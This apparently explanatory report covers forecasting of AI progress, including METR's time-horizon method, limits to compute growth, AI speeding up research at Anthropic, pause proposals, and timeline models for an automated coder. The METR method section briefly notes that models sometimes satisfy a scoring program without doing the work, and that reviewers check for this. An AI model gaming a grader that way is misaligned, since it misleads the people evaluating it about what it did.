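Training compute did not speed up in the same way. It has followed a single fivefold trend since 2020, so tracking compute alone would have missed the biggest change in the pace of progress in years. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that two years of faster improvement left models with time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have given, or roughly two extra years of progress, without any faster growth in compute. It attributes this to reinforcement learning, which gave companies a cheap new source of improvement.

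### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its unit is easy to understand because METR measures AI against people.

It starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which has had 228 tasks since January 2026. Some take a person a few seconds, such as answering a factual question about a programming language. Others take hours. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies without losing any of its functions takes about eight. Every task comes with clear instructions and a program that scores the result.

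METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not get enough valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

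The AI gets the same instructions and six attempts at each task. Reviewers check suspicious successes, since models sometimes find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = c − k log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and c and k are constants fitted to that AI's results. Suppose c is 4.2 and k is 0.6. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so log₂ t is 7 and the time horizon is 128 minutes. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the time horizon is about 26 minutes. Both time horizons describe the same AI, so anyone comparing time horizons has to check that the success rates match.

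The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon can combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at a task it has failed may therefore never succeed.

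### Seven months, or three

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and METR found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, but had data on few models. In January 2026 it published a revision with more tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
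|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The match in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

The other two rows changed even though the AIs had not. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and so measure a slightly different trend.

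The choice of period affects the estimated growth rate more than the choice of tasks does. In one year, a one-hour time horizon would grow to under four hours at the rate in the first row and to 17 hours at the rate in the last. The longer record includes more models, but many of them came before reinforcement learning became so important. The shorter record describes current methods but has few points, so one unusual model can shift the trend.

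ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the results depend on the human times.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* allowed for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty in averaging times from only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were much less stable, and a consistent error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error wouldn't change the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same number. But it would shift the date when the trend reaches a given level by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the post-2023 pace.

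The slope could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the newest models' time horizons would be underestimated the most. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

A tenfold increase in time horizon is also easier to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and METR's method doesn't assume it, because METR estimates time horizons without using release dates. But some of the rapid rise after GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes, was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

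### Above 16 hours

METR can locate an AI's limit only if some of its test tasks are too hard for the AI, and by early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When the estimate was about 14.5 hours, Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved it to 8 or 20. The estimates also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

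An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. A planner can still conclude that a model measured above 16 hours is better than one measured well below it, but not that a model at 40 hours is better than one at 20.

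Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and four attempts at least $32,000. METR would also have to find experienced programmers willing to take a month off work. It had already measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

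METR published a newer set of tests on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

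That weakness is consistent with how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The old tasks all had automatic scoring, so they came from the kind of work at which AI was improving fastest.

All these results also describe publicly available models. Companies have stronger models internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that progress at the company was about twice its earlier rate.

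### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours. If the trend since 2019 continued, at slightly less than two doublings a year, the longest would reach somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra thought the recent pace might be faster, so she chose a median of 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

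On 5 March, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and already had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess for December was a time horizon of more than 100 hours.

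She had extended the trend correctly, but the trend depended on where she started it. METR's revision came out two weeks after her forecast and put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Over the 13 months from its release to the end of 2026, the three doubling times in that revision lead to very different places:

| Trend used | Implied time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 (196 days) | 22 hours |
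| Since 2023 (131 days) | 43 hours |
| Since 2024 (89 days) | 116 hours |

Cotra's median was close to the slowest of these, and the fastest was far outside her range. Someone planning in January would have done better to prepare for anything between 22 and 116 hours.

The 12-hour estimate alone was not strong evidence against Cotra's forecast, because its confidence interval began at 5.3 hours, which was already the estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra didn't take the number literally either, and gave more weight to the individual tasks, whose results don't depend on fitting a curve. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in the collection that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, and that evidence doesn't depend on a fitted curve either.

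Predicting faster progress than the trend had been a mistake only a few months earlier. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly convincing arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5 arrived that month with a time horizon of a little over two hours. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. The trend was therefore more accurate than the arguments for faster progress in 2025, but less accurate in early 2026. Two cases are too few to show which will usually be more accurate, but they suggest how large the errors can be. The eight-hour possibility was about three and a half times too high within one year, and Cotra's first median was less than a quarter of her second.

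### What a time horizon leaves out

A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a person. People often misread a time horizon of eight hours as meaning that an AI can work alone for eight hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a model might finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two. It might also run all night on an easy task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

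Cotra thinks time horizon is a problematic measure of ability at longer lengths because longer tasks are easier to divide. A team can easily split up a month-long project, whereas it is nearly impossible to divide the repair of one small bug among several people. She thinks very few tasks inherently take a year. If that is right, an AI that can reliably do two-week tasks might handle much larger projects by splitting them up and keeping good records, and its time horizon could rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. She doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

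METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take skilled professionals who are new to them. Someone who already knows the project would often be much quicker, so an AI with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do what that person does in a day.

Assuming that software tasks represent all work is a more serious mistake for the labour ministry. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Real jobs also involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can score. AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks whether it passes.

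Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work to do, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because METR had not measured those models on the same scale, so he inferred their horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at the post-2023 pace. A research manager who read METR's chart as a forecast for her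 own team's work could therefore expect each new ability almost two years too early. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would increase her error.

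## Judging how long the trends will last

Extending a trend means assuming that its causes will continue, and they may end at different times. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 because developers have trained each model for longer, bought better chips and spent more money. A planner can ask what would stop each of these causes.

### The parts of fivefold growth

The three growth factors in this table multiply to 5. The spending figure is calculated by dividing 5 by the other two.

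| Part | Growth per year | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training runs | 1.4 times | Starting later, with better chips and methods, becomes the better choice |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49 times | Chip designers run out of improvements |
| Spending per month of training | 2.4 times | Investors, power companies or chip factories can't keep up |

Epoch AI used 38 large language models released since 2020 to estimate how fast training time is growing. Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because chips and methods are improving. If a company wants the best model it can have by a fixed date, starting a month earlier adds a month of training but commits the company to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of T years is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI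 estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware per dollar 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. That makes g about 1.4 and the best run length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

On the current trend, leading developers reach this limit in May 2027. Epoch AI's 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029, so they may already have reached it. Once training runs stop getting longer, annual compute growth falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4), and a hundredfold increase takes 3.6 years instead of 2.9. Developers could make up the difference by building data centres faster or spreading a run across several of them.

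Faster research would bring the limit closer. If algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the same formula would give a best training run length of under five months.

### The world's supply of chips

Training compute is growing fivefold a year, while sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold. If both rates last, the largest training run's share of the world's AI compute will double every year. Starting from an assumed 5%, the share would reach 100% in about 4.3 years (log₂(100 ÷ 5)).

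Both the starting share and the growth of supply are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. It puts OpenAI's share at 10–15% at the end of that year, which OpenAI has to divide between training, experiments and serving users. One training run may therefore use much less than 5%.

| Share used by the largest run today | Years to 100% if world compute grows 2.5 times a year | Years to 100% if it grows 3 times a year |
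|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 9.0 |

Growth will slow well before a single training run uses 100% of the world's compute, since other companies and uses need chips too. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of it. In its example, those two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than chip production.

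### Power, money and data

Electricity has not yet stopped the growth. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, growing about threefold a year. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The company's computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will have grown somewhat more slowly from 2025, about 2.5-fold a year.

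Money looks like a tighter limit. Epoch AI expects companies to spend on AI chips and data centres at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, continuing to quadruple their compute every year would require total spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. If spending only doubled each year, it would still rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop otherwise, because companies can add chips every year on a constant budget and developers can still find better methods.

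Customers are paying for part of the expansion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The combined growth rate would rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sped up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, which makes Anthropic a larger part of the total. Todd asks whether Anthropic can sustain tenfold growth once it earns most of the revenue. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, and its growth slowed about tenfold after the dot-com boom.

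Data is the hardest limit to judge, because the leading developers don't publish how much they use. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. If training data grew 2.2-fold a year, as balanced scaling would require, a comparable model at the end of 2028 would need about 370 trillion tokens, or the text of nearly three billion 100,000-word books. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts instead of human text, but it works mainly where a computer can check the answers. A shortage of text might therefore slow progress in law or management while software abilities kept improving.

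### From compute growth to time horizons

Someone who expects compute growth to slow still has to work out how much that would slow the growth of AI ability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that if compute growth halves, the growth of time horizons halves too.

They start by assuming that the time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

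Y = F(A × C)

Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, because better algorithms get the same result from less compute. F can be almost any smooth function. Writing g for the yearly growth rate of each quantity, it follows that

g_Y = γ(g_A + g_C)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%.

The next assumption concerns research. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E, and improvements become harder to find as the algorithms get better:

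g_A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithms improve faster and faster until A^β catches up. If it grows more slowly, progress slows until the two match. In the long run they grow at the same rate, so λg_E = βg_A, which gives

g_A = (λ ÷ β) × g_E

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, g, and the equations combine into

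g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × g

As long as γ, λ and β stay constant, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. The paper infers that γ is constant because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. It estimates γ at about 0.45 and uses 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At these values, ten times the compute multiplies time horizons by about 2.8 through bigger training runs and by 2.7 through better algorithms, or about 7.7 in all.

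Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on tests other than METR's. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

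Once each combination of model family and test had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation among 30 data points. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Correcting for this with the 2022 scaling law raised the share explained to 95%. A curve with diminishing returns to compute explained 97%.

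The researchers call the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because they come from only two model families. Any other theory in which γ is constant would pass the same test. Both families also predate the widespread use of reinforcement learning for reasoning, so they can't show whether γ changed at that point.

### Which abilities a slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030 in their forecast. The projection implies that compute will grow at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In their model, AI that succeeds half the time on one-month tasks arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend suggests. AI that succeeds 80% of the time on those tasks arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests.

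Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If growth halves at the start of 2028, an ability that the old trend would have produced a year later takes two years and arrives at the start of 2030. One that was three years away takes six and arrives in 2034. Diminishing returns make the delays even longer. With the curve that fitted slightly better, the delay to a one-week time horizon grows from two years to seven.

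These dates assume the old doubling time of seven months, about twice as long as the recent one that *METR Time Horizons* gives. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models. Two straight lines predicted those three best, which suggests a single change of pace up to that point rather than continuous acceleration. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so at least one of the supposed constants in the formula probably changed.

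At the faster pace, AI could reach some milestones before a slowdown in 2028. By May 2026 METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would require 3.4 more doublings, which would take two years at the old rate and one at the new. At the new rate, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2027, before compute growth is due to slow.

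The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, so a million skilled AI researchers would make no difference without more chips for their experiments. This rules out a software-driven take-off, in which AI improves its own algorithms, becomes better at research, and so improves them faster, without much extra hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a take-off begins, if one ever does.

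Relaxing the assumption makes a large difference. In the version of the formula with human researchers, labour counts for about two thirds of the input to research. If AI made the effective amount of labour grow tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold, while compute kept growing fivefold, time horizons would eventually grow about one and a half times as fast.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. They took no payment. They mainly used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with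 progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | How many times as fast |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. A planner who wants a growth rate for the whole industry should probably use a figure closer to 1.4 than to 2.

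METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

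If the finding is right, individual researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall speed-up. If chips and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and the contribution from chips hasn't changed, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the pace with the same compute takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

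Cotra allows for uncertainty and puts the initial increase at four- to ninefold. She then raises her guess to about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. People often misjudge how much AI helps them, so these reports are weaker evidence than the test scores. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

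### How much of the speed-up depends on chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, because otherwise they will have more ideas than they can test. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling the rate of progress would take about 7.4 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, but only three times as much if compute also tripled. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

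This is compatible with METR's confidence about training compute, because Tadepalli means the compute used for experiments. The disagreement matters for how long the acceleration can last. If AI labour drives most of it, progress could continue to accelerate after chip supplies tighten. If experiments matter as much as Tadepalli thinks, a chip shortage would slow research as well as training, much as Whitfill and colleagues predict. Rules limiting research compute could then also slow AI considerably.

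Sceptics of a software-driven take-off add that many important improvements to algorithms work only in very large models, so a company can't discover them through cheap experiments on small ones. They also expect the messy parts of a researcher's job to be about as hard to automate as other office work. METR's assessment makes it look unlikely that AI will fail to speed up research at all, but it can't show whether progress will keep accelerating or settle at a faster but steady pace.

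### Whether current methods are enough

Compute could keep growing and still not produce transformative AI if an important ability, such as continual learning, needs a fundamentally different method. Developers now fix a model's parameters before customers use it. The model can keep notes while it works, but it doesn't learn from experience as a new employee does. Some critics argue that a system trained mainly by imitation can't become one that keeps learning, so developers would need a different design from the start. If they are right, nobody can say how long it would take to find that design.

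Critics also argue that AI is good at applying a pattern to new cases but poor at the more radical jumps that original research and good fiction require. On this view, larger models will keep getting better at much the same things.

Defenders of current methods reply that developers moved beyond pure imitation when they adopted reinforcement learning. They suspect that cost holds back continual learning more than any technical barrier does. A company that let its own copy of a model learn on the job would have to start again whenever a better model came out, which now happens every few months. They also expect developers to respond if scaling stops working. AI companies have little reason to risk much on new designs while larger models keep improving, but if progress stalled, they could all put their best researchers on the problem at once.

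How much this matters depends on what AI would have to learn on the job. Suppose an AI needed a hundred times as many examples as a person. If an employee learns a task after seeing it five or ten times, the AI would need 500 or 1,000 demonstrations, and few managers would have the patience to give that many. The AI could still do a lot of work that doesn't change much, and perhaps transform the economy that way. But it might never be able to run a laboratory, where the staff constantly face problems nobody has seen before.

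METR's findings count somewhat against the critics, because models with fixed parameters already seem to be speeding up AI research. The critics can answer that METR measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks, where continual learning matters least. Better evidence would come from work that lasts for months, with changing goals and few chances to check the result. If AI improved at such work as fast as it has at programming, the argument that it needs a new method would be much weaker.

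### Delays that companies choose

AI companies can also slow a trend deliberately. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and when training starts, the company can use any better algorithms it has found.

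Waiting periods do more, because they slow the research itself:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

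Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because every new AI model has to wait. But each wait sets researchers back by less than its full length, since they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland used the same forecasting model, so the agreement between the two results is not independent confirmation.

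Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that AI needs six more generations once it is improving itself. Even if all research stopped during every wait, six waits would add only 84 days, whereas Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain a year or two. For someone planning around the trend, the delay from Anthropic's current commitments is smaller than the ordinary uncertainty in the doubling time.

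### Why the yearly chance may rise and then fall

A slowdown also changes how the chance of transformative AI is spread over the years. Nobody knows how much compute it will take, or whether compute is enough at all. The faster compute grows, the more of the possible range developers cover each year. The chance of reaching the required amount in a given year is therefore roughly the number of orders of magnitude compute grows that year, multiplied by the chance that the required amount lies within any one of them.

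Suppose a forecaster thought in 2022 that each further tenfold increase in training compute had a 4% chance of being enough. AI is now much more capable, so she puts the chance at 10%. She assumes that training runs stop getting longer after 2027 and that spending stops growing after 2030, so that from then on compute grows only through better chips.

| Year | Growth in training compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Chance per order of magnitude | Chance of arrival that year |
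|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 times | 0.70 | 4% | 2.8% |
| 2027 | 5 times | 0.70 | 10% | 7.0% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 3.6 times | 0.55 | 10% | 5.5% |
| From 2031 | 1.5 times | 0.17 | 10% | 1.7% |

Her yearly chance of arrival rises as AI approaches the level that might be enough, peaks in 2027 and then falls as compute growth slows. She gives a 24% chance of arrival from 2027 to 2030. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, her 1.7% chance for 2031 rises to about 2.3%, far below the 7% she gave for 2027. She should then expect a longer wait than she does today, rather than move the same forecast four years later.

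Faster research would make the peak higher and the later fall steeper, because faster improvement in algorithms would cover more of the range early and leave less for later. Doubts about current methods lower the whole curve. The forecaster would halve every figure from 2027 onwards if they decided that 10% was right only assuming current methods can work, and gave that an even chance. The curve could also rise again if a stall led companies to look for and find a new method.

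## Turning a trend into a range of dates

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster needs to know how fast something is growing and what level it has to reach. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a model that calculates a date from three numbers, so anyone can check the arithmetic and see which number affects the date most.

### Three numbers and a date

The model forecasts the automated coder from coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to how fast engineers work, so the model tracks uplift minus 1, which is the part AI adds. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that this part doubles at a steady rate. The wait is then

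months = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is uplift today, U₁ is the uplift an automated coder would give, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2, 20 and 5 months. The part AI adds has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Arrival |
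|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The uplift needed affects the forecast least of the three. The project's full model gives 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months. Present uplift matters much more, especially when it is small. An engineer would struggle to notice the difference between a present uplift of 1.04 and 1.2, but it changes the forecast by almost a year.

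Estimates of present uplift span nearly the whole table. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, which presumably means a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between these.

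The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part AI adds grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of just under two months each. But the later survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. If Mythos Preview had come out when the trend predicted a model that capable, each doubling would have taken about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. The surveys are also hard to compare, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

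Newer estimates of uplift disagree even more. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working 12 times as fast by October. He calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that into a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

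His figures fit the rule that making everyone s times as fast has the same effect as having s² times as many people. With a speed-up of 7, a company could lose 48 of every 49 researchers and break even, because 7² is 49. Losing 40% of staff is equivalent to a speed-up of √(1 ÷ 0.6), or 1.3. OpenAI's question compared new AI with older AI, so 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Both figures also cover research as a whole, not only coding. If they were used in the three-number model anyway, an uplift of 12 would put the automated coder 4 months away and an uplift of 1.3 would put it 30 months away.

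### Time horizons and revenue

The AI Futures Project's full model is based on effective compute, a single measure that combines computing power and better algorithms. One input is the amount of effective compute an automated coder requires, which the forecasters estimate in three ways, from uplift, time horizons and revenue.

Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, but a forecast based on them depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In April Kokotajlo required a time horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours, at an 80% success rate. The best models reached three hours at that success rate the same month, according to Todd. Getting from three hours to 2,000 takes 9.4 doublings. At a constant four months each, the doublings would take a little over three years, until mid-2029. If each took 10% less time than the one before, they would take about 25 months, until May 2028.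 Forecasters disagree strongly about whether, and by how much, the doubling time will shorten.

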